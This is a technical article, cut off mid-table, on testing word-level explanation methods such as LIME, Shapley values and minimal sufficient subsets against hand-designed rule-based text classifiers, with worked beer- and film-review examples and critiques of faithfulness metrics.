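# Testing explanation methods for language models on hand-designed text classifiers with known decision rules

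## Why test an explanation method on a classifier whose rule is known?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label or a score to a piece of writing, for example by marking a message as spam or a review as positive. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, many of them language models, that learned the task from examples, so nobody wrote down the rule they follow. An explanation method, or explainer, takes such a model, called the target model, and one input, and reports what the prediction depended on. For text, the report is usually a highlight, meaning a score for each word or a short list of the words that mattered.

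Suppose a language model labels a beer review positive and an explainer highlights "amazing" and "smell". To check the highlight, a user would need to know what the model relied on, which is the information they lack. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers still use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions.

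A hand-designed classifier can avoid this problem. A person writes a small classifier as explicit rules, runs the explainer on it, and checks whether the explainer recovers the words the rules use. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known examples, several miniature models that score the sentiment of beer reviews.

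### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the target model does, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often conflated the two. An older experiment shows why they should be kept separate.

The experiment used LIME, an explainer introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME makes copies of a text with random sets of words removed and records the target model's score for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those scores, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and reports that model's weights for a few words.

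Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of posts it had not seen before. For one post, LIME's explanation included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the word was a strong predictor of that class in the training data. The explanation was therefore very probably faithful to the classifier, even though it was implausible as a reason for deciding that a post is about atheism. If LIME had highlighted "God" and "belief" instead, readers would have accepted the explanation and missed the classifier's fault.

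Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of explanations, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it.

### Additive weights and minimal sufficient subsets

Most explainers that work with words produce one of two kinds of explanation. The first, an additive explanation, gives every word a weight. For a target model $m$ that gives a text $x$ the score $m(x)$, the weights add up to $m(x) - m(b)$, where $b$ is a baseline input that carries no information, such as a text with every word blanked out. A word with a positive weight pushed the score towards the prediction, and a word with a negative weight pushed it away.

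Many sets of weights have the right sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods share the additive form, and that only one choice of weights has three properties together. The weights must sum to the prediction, and a feature missing from the input must get zero. Lastly, if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, its weight must not fall. The weights that satisfy all this are the Shapley values, which game theorists devised for dividing a joint gain fairly among players:

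$$w_i(m,x)=\sum_{x'\subseteq x\setminus\{x_i\}}\frac{|x'|!\,(|x|-|x'|-1)!}{|x|!}\,\bigl[m(x'\cup\{x_i\})-m(x')\bigr]$$

Here $x'$ runs over every subset of the other words, including the empty one, and vertical bars denote the number of words. The term in square brackets is the change in score when word $i$ is added to $x'$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the text's words in which exactly the words of $x'$ come before word $i$. A word's Shapley value is therefore the average change in score from adding it, taken over all orderings.

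The other aim is a minimal sufficient subset, a set of words $s$ taken from $x$ that meets two conditions:

$$m(s)=m(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad m(s')\neq m(x)\ \text{ for every } s'\subset s$$

The words in $s$ alone give the same prediction, and no smaller selection from them does. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) uses a looser version that suits real networks, in which the score on $s$ only has to reach a chosen threshold. Trying every subset of a long review is infeasible, so the procedure hides one word at a time, always choosing the word whose loss lowers the score least. It then restores words, starting with the last ones hidden, until the score reaches the threshold.

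Both kinds of explanation need scores for texts with words missing. Hiding or deleting words to see how the prediction changes is called occlusion. A tester can replace a word with a neutral placeholder, which keeps the other words in their positions, or delete it and close the gap. The choice of placeholder also matters, because Carter and colleagues found that replacing features with zeros disturbed predictions more than replacing them with their average value.

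A two-word review, "not bad", is enough to compute everything by hand. Let the rule give these scores:

| Words left visible | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "bad" | −0.6 |
| "not", "bad" | 0.3 |

With two words, the formula weights each subset by one half. The Shapley value of "bad" is ½(−0.6 − 0) + ½(0.3 − 0) = −0.15, and that of "not" is ½(0 − 0) + ½(0.3 + 0.6) = 0.45. The two sum to 0.3, as they must. The only minimal sufficient subset is {"not", "bad"}, since neither word alone gives 0.3.

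So "bad" is evidence against the mildly positive score according to the Shapley values, but indispensable to that score according to the subset. Occlusion, which hides one word at a time, gives a third answer. Hiding "not" lowers the score by 0.9 and hiding "bad" lowers it by 0.3, so both words seem to support it.

### How researchers usually test explainers

*Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) lists four common ways of evaluating explainers. The most direct is to run the explainer on a target model that people can already understand, typically a linear regression or a decision tree. This measures faithfulness accurately, but it is uncertain whether success on such simple models predicts success on the large networks that people want explained.

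Researchers also create synthetic tasks by choosing which features determine the label, then train a network on the resulting data. L2X, an explainer that selects a subset of features, was tested on four such tasks. The network can be arbitrarily complex, but Camburu and colleagues point out that it may learn a simpler function from artificial data than a real task would require, which makes it easier to explain.

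An easier approach relies on the weak assumption that an accurate model behaves sensibly. In sentiment analysis, for instance, an explainer earns credit for highlighting adjectives and adverbs that agree with the prediction. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then replaced the questions with empty strings. The model kept its original answer in 64% of cases. This approach would penalize an explainer for giving the question no importance in those cases, even though the explanation might well be correct.

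In the last method on the list, people see some predictions with explanations and then try to predict the model's output on new examples. The explainer that helps them more is judged better. Camburu and colleagues consider this a good proxy for practical use, though it takes a lot of resources for complex networks. A related method measures how well people do their own task when they can see the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because good-looking highlights would accompany correct predictions, even though the highlights would have no connection to how the model reached its output.

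Another family of tests, which Sun describes as the common way of checking highlights, uses occlusion on the trained model itself. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the tester deletes the highlighted words, and a large drop counts as good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words remain, and a small drop counts as good. These scores are popular because they work on any model and require no known rule.

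These tests can favor some explainers over others. Deleting a word and recording the change is already a way of explaining a classifier, as Ju and colleagues observe, so the test partly measures how closely an explainer resembles the test's own method. They compared three explainers on a sentiment classifier, keeping the classifier and the explanations the same and changing only how the test altered the text. When the test deleted words, the explainer that works by deletion came first, with 0.541 against 0.477 and 0.466. When the test swapped words for likely substitutes, an explainer built on substitution came first. The remaining explainer came first when the test filled the gaps with padding.

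Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove more generally that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They argue that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of measure. That seems right, but a tester who only wants to know whether an explainer makes mistakes still has no fixed standard to compare it against.

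### A known model and a known dataset

A hand-designed classifier has a known rule to check explanations against. Other readable models do too, but here the designer chooses the rule. To test a suspected weakness in an explanation method, the designer can include a negation, two opinions that cancel out, or several aspects of which only one counts. The rules also take very little compute to run. For a short review, the tester can score every subset of words and compute the Shapley values exactly, so approximation error can't explain an odd result.

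Camburu and colleagues defend their rule-based models with two arguments. First, nobody knows how a complex network decides, so a test with a definite answer needs a simpler model. Second, any peculiarity an explainer has on simple models will probably persist on complex ones, since networks also sometimes rely on simple combinations of words. The first argument is solid, but the second is a reasonable guess that tests on rule-based models cannot confirm.

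A real network can be trained on a dataset with a known rule, but it may learn a different rule, so the dataset's rule is not a reliable standard for judging explanations of the network. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. A faithful explanation has to match the model, even where the model has learned the wrong pattern.

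*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of how a model can use different features from those that determine the labels. Suppose the labels in a dataset depend only on features A and B, but features C and D are correlated with A and B. A network trained on this data may base its predictions on C and D and still be very accurate. An explainer that correctly identifies C and D would then fail a test that counts only A and B as correct.

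A network trained on data built around a known rule may not learn that rule. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data while ignoring the centre.

Agarwal and colleagues generate data whose features are statistically independent, and they prove that any accurate model must then follow the intended rule. Words in ordinary reviews are far from independent, so this approach is hard to apply to text. Zhang and colleagues instead set the network's weights by hand. Camburu and colleagues (2019) use a trained network, but its structure lets them identify words that had no effect on its prediction.

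Writing the model as plain rules is the simplest solution, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that rule-based classifiers can only test explainers that work from inputs and outputs. Many explainers compute gradients inside a network, and a list of if-then rules has no gradients. Also, as Zhang and colleagues stress for their own version of the test, failure on a single model refutes the claim that an explainer is faithful on every model of some class, but a pass on one model doesn't show that it is faithful on the others.

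Such tests are a small part of current practice. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) collected 362 papers that each proposed a new or modified way of scoring explanations without human subjects, and sorted the methods into 41 groups. The largest group, comparison with a dataset's answer key, has 119 papers. Occlusion guided by the explanation has 75, and "White Box Model Check", where tests on hand-designed classifiers belong, has 12.

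DFKI's online catalogue, which accompanies the review, splits the largest group, 119 papers, into 69 that use human annotation, which measures plausibility, and 50 that use synthetic data. It lists the same main assumption for both, that a model which predicts accurately does so for the intended reasons. White-box tests do not require this assumption. The target models listed for them include linear models, decision trees and small networks with manually set parameters. Testers compare the explainer's weights with the true ones or, where the model uses only some of the features, count how many of those the explainer found and how many false ones it added.

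Dembinsky and colleagues recommend tests with such special set-ups mainly for researchers comparing explainers in general. These tests are less useful to someone with one fixed application, who needs to know whether the explanation of a particular prediction is right.

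## Does a known rule settle which explanation is correct?

A tester who wrote the classifier knows how it arrives at every score. Camburu and colleagues argue that a prediction can still have several correct explanations in terms of its words, and they show this with a very short sentiment model. It scores film reviews by working through four lines in order:

1. If the review contains "very good", return 0.9.
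2. Otherwise, if it contains "nice", return 0.7.
3. Otherwise, if it contains "good", return 0.6.
4. Otherwise, return 0.

### Two correct answers for one score

For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the model returns 0.7. Only "good" and "nice" can affect the score, so every other word has a Shapley value of zero. Adding "nice" raises the score by 0.7 if "good" is absent and by 0.1 if it is present, so the Shapley value of "nice" is the average, 0.4. Adding "good" raises the score by 0.6 if "nice" is absent and doesn't change it otherwise, so the Shapley value of "good" is 0.3. The only minimal sufficient subset is {"nice"}, because "nice" alone gives 0.7 and "good" alone gives 0.6.

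The program stopped at the line for "nice" and never reached the line for "good", which suggests that "good" doesn't matter here. But if "nice" had been missing, "good" would have kept the score at 0.6 instead of 0.

The answer also depends on how closely a subset has to reproduce the score. Camburu and colleagues treat a difference of 0.1 as significant, so {"good"} fails. Under Carter and colleagues' looser definition, a threshold of 0.6 would make {"good"} a minimal sufficient subset too.

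The disagreement is sharper for "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", which scores 0.9. Three words matter, and they form eight subsets:

| Words left visible | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "nice" | 0.7 |
| "very" | 0 |
| "good" | 0.6 |
| "nice", "very" | 0.7 |
| "nice", "good" | 0.7 |
| "very", "good" | 0.9 |
| "nice", "very", "good" | 0.9 |

With three words, the Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/3 to the change when a word is added to nothing, 1/6 to the change when it joins each single word, and 1/3 to the change when it joins both others:

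$$\begin{aligned}
w_{\text{good}} &= \tfrac13(0.6-0)+\tfrac16(0.7-0.7)+\tfrac16(0.9-0)+\tfrac13(0.9-0.7)\approx 0.417\\
w_{\text{nice}} &= \tfrac13(0.7-0)+\tfrac16(0.7-0)+\tfrac16(0.7-0.6)+\tfrac13(0.9-0.9)\approx 0.367\\
w_{\text{very}} &= \tfrac13(0-0)+\tfrac16(0.7-0.7)+\tfrac16(0.9-0.6)+\tfrac13(0.9-0.7)\approx 0.117
\end{aligned}$$

The minimal sufficient subset is {"very", "good"}. It includes "very" and leaves out "nice", even though "nice" has about three times the Shapley value of "very".

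Camburu's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), calls the Shapley values a neighbourhood explanation and the subset a pointwise explanation. Both descriptions of the model are true. The Shapley values average over the review and all its shortened versions, so they give "nice" credit for setting the score in every version that contains it but lacks the full phrase "very good". The subset describes only the complete review, in which "very good" settled the score and "nice" made no difference.

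The two approaches overlap somewhat, since checking whether {"very", "good"} is sufficient also means running the model on a shortened review. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) show in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that, for models with two possible outputs, a feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding the feature increases the sufficiency of a random subset. The Shapley value therefore combines many sufficiency checks into one number, and a user cannot recover the individual results from it.

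The two explanations are often the same. For "The movie was good", both consist of "good" alone. Camburu and colleagues think this overlap probably helped hide the difference between them.

### The smaller and the larger of several numbers

Camburu and colleagues knew of only one earlier hint at their distinction, a brief one in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). The paper introduced Integrated Gradients, an explainer that moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the real input and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. One of its examples is a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both.

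Along that line, the first number is smaller, so only changes to it affect the output. Integrated Gradients therefore gives it all the credit. The Shapley values are ½ each, because neither number can raise the minimum above 0 without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues considered it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

This example doesn't match the keyword model exactly, though. Both answers are additive, and the minimal sufficient subset contains both numbers, since the smaller of 1 and 0 is 0. Integrated Gradients identifies something different, the number that limits the output.

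A function that returns the largest of several numbers is a closer match. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide credit for a profit among three men, who together earned $1 for each question the highest scorer got right. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earned $5. The most common answer was $3, $2 and $0, which are the Shapley values. The second man adds $4 if he comes before the first man, which happens in half of the orderings, and nothing otherwise, so he gets $2. The first man adds $5 if he comes before the second and $1 if he comes after, which averages $3. The minimal sufficient subset, by contrast, is the first man alone.

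Camburu and colleagues object that this result implies there is only one correct explanation. They take the chart to mean that every participant gave the Shapley answer, and they criticize Lundberg and Lee for mentioning neither the number of participants nor the instructions. They are partly mistaken, because the chart shows the most common answer among 52 people, according to its caption. But the caption doesn't give the share who agreed, and the main text doesn't reproduce the instructions.

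The story also weakens the evidence, because asking people to divide money encourages them to think about fair shares, which Shapley values were designed to calculate. If Lundberg and Lee had instead asked why the profit was $5, people might well have named only the first man.

### What a fair test requires

Suppose a tester marks explanations of the second review against {"very", "good"}. An explainer that computes Shapley values perfectly will find only one of the two words, because it ranks "good" and "nice" highest. If the tester instead uses the Shapley ranking as the answer key, a perfect subset explainer will lose marks for leaving out "nice". Both explainers are correct and score low only because of the choice of answer key. A score is fair only if the answer key contains the kind of answer the explainer is designed to produce.

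The papers that introduced the subset explainers L2X and INVASE compared subset explainers with Shapley explainers on synthetic datasets, even though the two kinds have different aims. Camburu and colleagues accept that those datasets are consistent with both kinds of explanation. They object that the papers never mention this, so readers may conclude that all explainers have the same aim.

A mismatch doesn't always lower an explainer's score. In the 2019 test by Camburu and colleagues, designed for subset explainers, LIME and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's tool for estimating Shapley values) beat L2X most of the time. A tester can also avoid the problem by penalizing only explanations that are wrong by every standard. No combination of words makes "movie" affect the keyword model's score, so an explainer that highlights "movie" is wrong whichever kind of explanation it was designed to give.

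The same issue affects tests without an answer key. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that for any scoring method, one can search directly for the explanation that scores best. Explanations found by optimizing comprehensiveness and sufficiency did about as well as those from existing explainers such as LIME, or better. Choosing a test therefore means choosing a definition of a good explanation, even if the tester never states it.

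Some recent work still assumes a single correct explanation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, for example, define it as a list of each feature's true contribution. To apply this definition to the keyword model, one would first have to decide what "contribution" means.

### What each explanation leaves out

Camburu and colleagues recommend reading the two explanations together, because each leaves out information that the other contains. For example, the Shapley values for the first review are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". Another model could return 0.7 for both words together, 0.1 for "nice" alone and 0 for "good" alone. Its Shapley values would be the same, although it needs both words to reach 0.7. The minimal sufficient subset is {"nice"} for the keyword model but {"nice", "good"} for the other model.

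Different rules can also produce the same subset. If the designer deleted the keyword model's line for "good", the subset for the first review would still be {"nice"}, but the Shapley value of "good" would fall from 0.3 to 0.

With both explanations, a user can conclude that "nice" is enough for the score of 0.7, and that "good" is redundant next to "nice" but still informative to the model in general. In this two-word case, the user can also work out what "good" scores alone. "Good" adds nothing once "nice" is present, so its Shapley value of 0.3 must be half of its score alone, which is therefore 0.6. With three or more words, the two explanations usually leave some scores undetermined. Camburu and colleagues did not test whether people understand a model better when they see both explanations, and left that to future user studies.

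### Later arguments about the right target

Some researchers reject the idea that both answers are acceptable. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values "fundamentally flawed" as explanations of models. In game theory every coalition of players counts, but the paper argues that some sets of features should not count in explaining a prediction.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, support this view with small models. One model has two features, each either 0 or 1. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. In the input to be explained, both features are 1.

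Here, a feature is treated as missing by averaging the output over its possible values. The average output is 0.75 with neither feature fixed, 1 with the first fixed, 1.25 with the second fixed and 1 with both fixed. The Shapley value of the first feature is ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0, and that of the second is ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25. The second feature therefore gets all the credit, even though the first alone determines the output for this input.

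Létoffé and colleagues call such scores misleading, meaning that a feature gets zero although it belongs to some minimal sufficient subset, or gets a nonzero score although it belongs to none. Because this definition already uses these subsets as the standard, the example can't show that they are the right standard. It does show that a Shapley value of zero doesn't mean the model ignored the feature, although zero is commonly read that way.

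Their own definition of sufficiency is stricter than Camburu and colleagues' because the chosen features must guarantee the prediction whatever values the others take. If the other words in a review can only be kept or removed, the keyword model's sufficient subsets stay the same. If any word can replace them, {"very", "good"} still guarantees 0.9, but {"nice"} no longer guarantees 0.7, because the new words might include "very good". So even people who agree to use sufficient subsets have to decide which altered texts count.

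Létoffé and colleagues also propose corrected scores. They give a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't, then apply the Shapley formula to these values. For the second review, with words either kept or removed, "very" and "good" would get ½ each and "nice" would get 0. These weights agree with the subset, so the choice between weights and subsets is separate from the choice of which question the explanation answers.

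They compared their scores with SHAP's on trained classifiers for tables and images, using a measure of agreement between rankings on which 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, but 0.05 to 0.7 on most others and 0 on images of handwritten digits. Evidently, the two sets of scores can rank features very differently outside toy examples. However, the corrected scores are hard to compute exactly. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that even for very simple classes of classifiers, deciding whether a feature is relevant in this sense is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient general method. A tester can still check every case when the review is short and the classifier is hand-designed.

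Other researchers add new targets for explanations. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of features necessary if hiding it returns the prediction to its baseline. In the second review, the sufficient set {"very", "good"} is not necessary, because hiding it leaves "nice" and a score of 0.7. The smallest necessary set is {"nice", "good"}, because "very" alone scores 0. Only the full set of three words is exactly both sufficient and necessary. The paper argues that either kind of set can miss important features, and it proposes a search that balances sufficiency and necessity.

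Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, give each word separate scores for necessity and sufficiency. When they applied this to hate speech detectors, different combinations of the two scores for words naming identity groups corresponded to different kinds of false alarm. This is some evidence that separate scores are useful for real text classifiers, at least for finding their faults.

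*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), which deals with tabular data, looks for the features that best predict the model's outputs on realistic inputs. Under this approach, the correct explanation of the keyword model would depend on the collection of reviews as well as the rule. If every review containing "nice" also contained "very good", "nice" would be an excellent predictor of a score of 0.9, even though the model would never reach the line for "nice" in those reviews.

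Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because there are so many possible targets. They cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues with six explainers and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Before treating such a conflict as a real disagreement, they would check that both explainers explain the same output using the same features, baseline and treatment of missing features, and then measure each explainer's approximation error.

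Camburu had already suggested in a thesis that every paper introducing an explainer should have a "Specifications" section stating the explainer's intended behaviour, strengths and limitations. Sarpong and Commey turn a similar idea into a ten-item checklist for additive explanations. Once a tester has fixed these choices for a hand-designed classifier, the known rule determines the correct explanation, and the tester can calculate it.

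## What do explainers report for a model that reads only one aspect of a review?

The keyword model looked for a few phrases anywhere in a film review. In many real reviews, each opinion is about a particular aspect, and a drinker can love a beer's taste but dislike its smell. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020), another version of the paper that contains the keyword model, describes small models for such reviews. Two of them return the score of a single aspect, so an explanation of a smell score should give no weight to opinions about taste.

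### The five rules

All the beer-review models use the same five rules:

1. "Taste", "smell" and "appearance" are aspect words, and so are variations such as "Tastes".
2. Six sentiment words have fixed scores: "amazing" 1, "good" 0.6, "refreshing" 0.6, "peculiar" −0.3, "bad" −0.6 and "horrible" −1.
3. Each sentiment word belongs to the nearest aspect word. Hidden words still count towards the distance.
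4. A hidden word is neutral.
5. If several sentiment words belong to one aspect and have the same sign, the strongest one sets the aspect's score. If their signs differ, the aspect's score is their sum, clipped to the range from −1 to 1.

The model $m_S$ returns the score for smell, and $m_T$ returns the score for taste. A third model, $m_O$, adds up all the aspects.

Rule 3 keeps hidden words in their places to avoid ties. For example, if hiding "horrible" in "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" closed the gap and punctuation didn't count, "peculiar" would be one word away from both "Tastes" and "smell".

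Rule 3 leaves open whether a hidden aspect word keeps its sentiment words. The published Shapley values for this sentence can be reproduced only if it doesn't, so when "Tastes" is hidden, "horrible" goes to the nearest visible aspect word.

### "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell"

With the whole sentence visible, "horrible" belongs to "Tastes" and "peculiar" belongs to "smell", so $m_S$ returns −0.3. If "smell" is hidden, the score is 0 whatever else is visible. That leaves eight subsets to work out:

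| Words left visible | Score from $m_S$ |
|---|---|
| "smell" | 0 |
| "Tastes", "smell" | 0 |
| "horrible", "smell" | −1 |
| "peculiar", "smell" | −0.3 |
| "Tastes", "horrible", "smell" | 0 |
| "Tastes", "peculiar", "smell" | −0.3 |
| "horrible", "peculiar", "smell" | −1 |
| all four | −0.3 |

In both cases that score −1, "Tastes" is hidden and "horrible" attaches to "smell", so the model returns the score of a beer that smells horrible, even though the smell isn't described that way in the review.

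For four words, the Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/4 to the change when a word is added to nothing, 1/12 to the change when it joins each single word or each pair, and 1/4 to the change when it joins all three others. Leaving out the terms that are zero:

$$\begin{aligned}
w_{\text{smell}} &= \tfrac1{12}(-1)+\tfrac1{12}(-0.3)+\tfrac1{12}(-0.3)+\tfrac1{12}(-1)+\tfrac14(-0.3)\approx -0.29\\
w_{\text{Tastes}} &= \tfrac1{12}(0+1)+\tfrac14(-0.3+1)\approx 0.26\\
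w_{\text{horrible}} &= \tfrac1{12}(-1-0)+\tfrac1{12}(-1+0.3)\approx -0.14\\
w_{\text{peculiar}} &= \tfrac1{12}(-0.3)+\tfrac1{12}(-0.3)+\tfrac14(-0.3)\approx -0.13
\end{aligned}$$

These match the published values. "Peculiar" is the only word in the review that evaluates the smell, but it comes last. "Tastes" has twice its weight, and "horrible", which describes the taste, has slightly more weight than "peculiar".

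The line for "Tastes" shows that its weight comes from only two cases, when it is added to just "horrible" and "smell" and when it is added to all three other words. In both cases, the model stops applying "horrible" to "smell", so the score rises. Camburu and colleagues call such distortions artefacts of eliminating features. A removal artefact is importance that a word gets only because hiding words changes how the model reads the rest.

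If a sufficient subset must produce the same score, the only minimal one is {"peculiar", "smell"}, which is the explanation most people would want. For a negative prediction, Carter and colleagues' looser definition accepts any score that is at least as negative, so {"horrible", "smell"} would also pass, with a score of −1.

Their search procedure would return that subset here. It first hides "Tastes", the word whose loss weakens the prediction least, because hiding it moves the score from −0.3 to −1. It hides "peculiar" next, since that leaves the score at −1. It hides "horrible" and "smell" last, and restoring them takes the score past −0.3, so the procedure stops. A user would conclude that the model had found a horrible smell in the review.

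### The same review with a kind word about taste

Changing "horrible" to "amazing" makes the review "Tastes amazing, peculiar smell". The opinion of the smell is the same, and $m_S$ still returns −0.3. Only the two odd rows of the table change. {"Amazing", "smell"} now scores 1, and {"Amazing", "peculiar", "smell"} scores 0.7, because rule 5 adds 1 and −0.3 when the signs differ.

The Shapley values that follow from the rules are not the ones in the paper:

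| Word | "horrible" review | "amazing" review, by the rules | "amazing" review, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "smell" | −0.29 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| "Tastes" | 0.26 | −0.33 | 0.02 |
| "horrible" or "amazing" | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| "peculiar" | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.27 |

One changed sign accounts for the whole difference. If {"amazing", "peculiar", "smell"} scores −0.7 instead of 0.7, all four printed values come out exactly to two decimals. The value of "peculiar", for example, becomes

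$$\tfrac1{12}(-0.3)+\tfrac1{12}(-0.3)+\tfrac1{12}(-0.7-1)+\tfrac14(-0.3)\approx -0.27.$$

No rule gives −0.7 for those three words, so the most likely explanation is a calculation error. Camburu's thesis prints the same four values. Adding them up would not have exposed the error, because it didn't affect the score of the full text or the empty text.

The uncorrected printed values make the explanation look better than it is. They rank "peculiar" first by a wide margin, so a tester who checked only the top word would have passed the explanation. By the rules, "Tastes" ranks first, with more than twice the weight of "peculiar", and "amazing" ranks second.

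Camburu and colleagues used this pair of reviews to show how much the weights change when only the opinion of the taste changes. Their case is stronger with the corrected figures. The weight of "tastes" falls from 0.26 to −0.33, rather than to 0.02 as printed, and the weight of "smell" changes from clearly negative to slightly positive. Only the weight of "peculiar" stays about the same.

Without knowing the rules, a user could see a change like this by editing the taste word and explaining the review again. But the user would not know whether the explainer was wrong, because a trained network might actually combine the two opinions in a way that happened to leave the score at −0.3.

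### When the subset is the artefact

Hiding words creates a separate problem for subset explanations, as the taste model $m_T$ shows. In "Tastes good, refreshing", the sentiment words "good" and "refreshing" both score 0.6 and belong to "Tastes". Rule 5 counts only the strongest sentiment word, so the prediction is 0.6 with either word or with both. The review therefore has two minimal sufficient subsets, {"Tastes", "good"} and {"Tastes", "refreshing"}. Both are genuine, since hiding one word doesn't change the aspect of any other.

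An explainer can still miss one of these subsets. L2X and INVASE return only one. The method of Carter and colleagues can return several, but they cannot share words, so it cannot return two subsets that both contain "Tastes".

The Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 each for "good" and "refreshing". As with "nice" and "good" in the keyword model, a user can't tell from these weights alone whether the model needs both sentiment words or just one.

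The last sentence is "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." Both the paper and the thesis give its score under $m_T$ as 0.6. By the rules it has to be 1, because the first "amazing" belongs to "Tastes" and is worth 1. The printed Shapley values agree with the rules on this, as they sum to 1:

| Word | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| "Tastes" | 0.58 |
| first "amazing" | 0.42 |
| second "amazing" | 0.08 |
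| "smell" | −0.08 |

The subset {"Tastes", first "amazing"} is minimal and sufficient, as it should be. {"Tastes", second "amazing"} is also a minimal sufficient subset, but only as an artefact of hiding "smell". With "smell" hidden, the second "amazing" has no aspect word of its own, so the model attaches it to "Tastes" at the other end of the review and gives a score of 1. A search that hides one word at a time could return either subset, depending on how it breaks ties.

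Here the Shapley values give the better explanation. The second "amazing" gets a fifth of the attribution of the first, since it changes the score only when it is added to "Tastes" alone, a case with a weight of 1/12. "Smell" gets the same amount with the opposite sign, because it cancels the effect of the second "amazing".

Misread shortened reviews therefore affect the two kinds of explanation differently. A single misread review adds some error to several Shapley values, and the amount depends on its weight in the average. A minimal sufficient subset depends on far fewer shortened reviews, so it can be unaffected by the misreading, as {"peculiar", "smell"} is, or be entirely an artefact of it.

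### Is the weight on "Tastes" a mistake?

The Shapley values can be defended, since they are exact and use only scores that $m_S$ actually returns. "Tastes" affects the outcome in a sense, because it keeps "horrible" from counting against the smell. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept a similar point about trained models in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. If a tester replaces some words and the prediction changes, the replacement caused the change, however strange the new text is.

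Their objection concerns how people interpret explanations. A reader who sees a positive weight on a word expects the model to treat that word as evidence for a higher score. If the weight comes from something else, they call the explanation socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg. The weight of 0.26 on "Tastes" is an example. Few readers would guess that it means the word stops another word from being misread, and many would think the model counts a mention of taste as a positive sign about the smell.

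The causes differ, however. Hase and colleagues worry about texts unlike anything in the training data, where the prediction depends partly on the random starting weights. In their example, a network is trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary, so an explainer that replaces the word with a mask token always gets the score of a token the network never saw in training. Their remedy is to also train on copies of the texts with most words removed, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. But $m_S$ has no training data and no random weights, and its rules specify exactly how it handles a hidden word. Removal artefacts can evidently occur even when the model's behaviour on shortened texts is fully specified.

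One might hope that a stricter notion of sufficiency would separate the genuine subsets from the artefacts. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three notions:

- Baseline sufficiency, which Camburu and colleagues use, sets all the other features to fixed neutral values.
- Probabilistic sufficiency draws the other features at random and asks for the same prediction with a high enough probability.
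- Robust sufficiency requires the same prediction for every allowed setting of the other features.

Each remaining word in the beer reviews is either visible or hidden, with equal probability in the probabilistic test. Words the rules don't use can be ignored.

| Review and subset | Same score with all other words hidden | Share of versions with the same score | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| "horrible" review: {"peculiar", "smell"} | yes | 3 of 4 | no |
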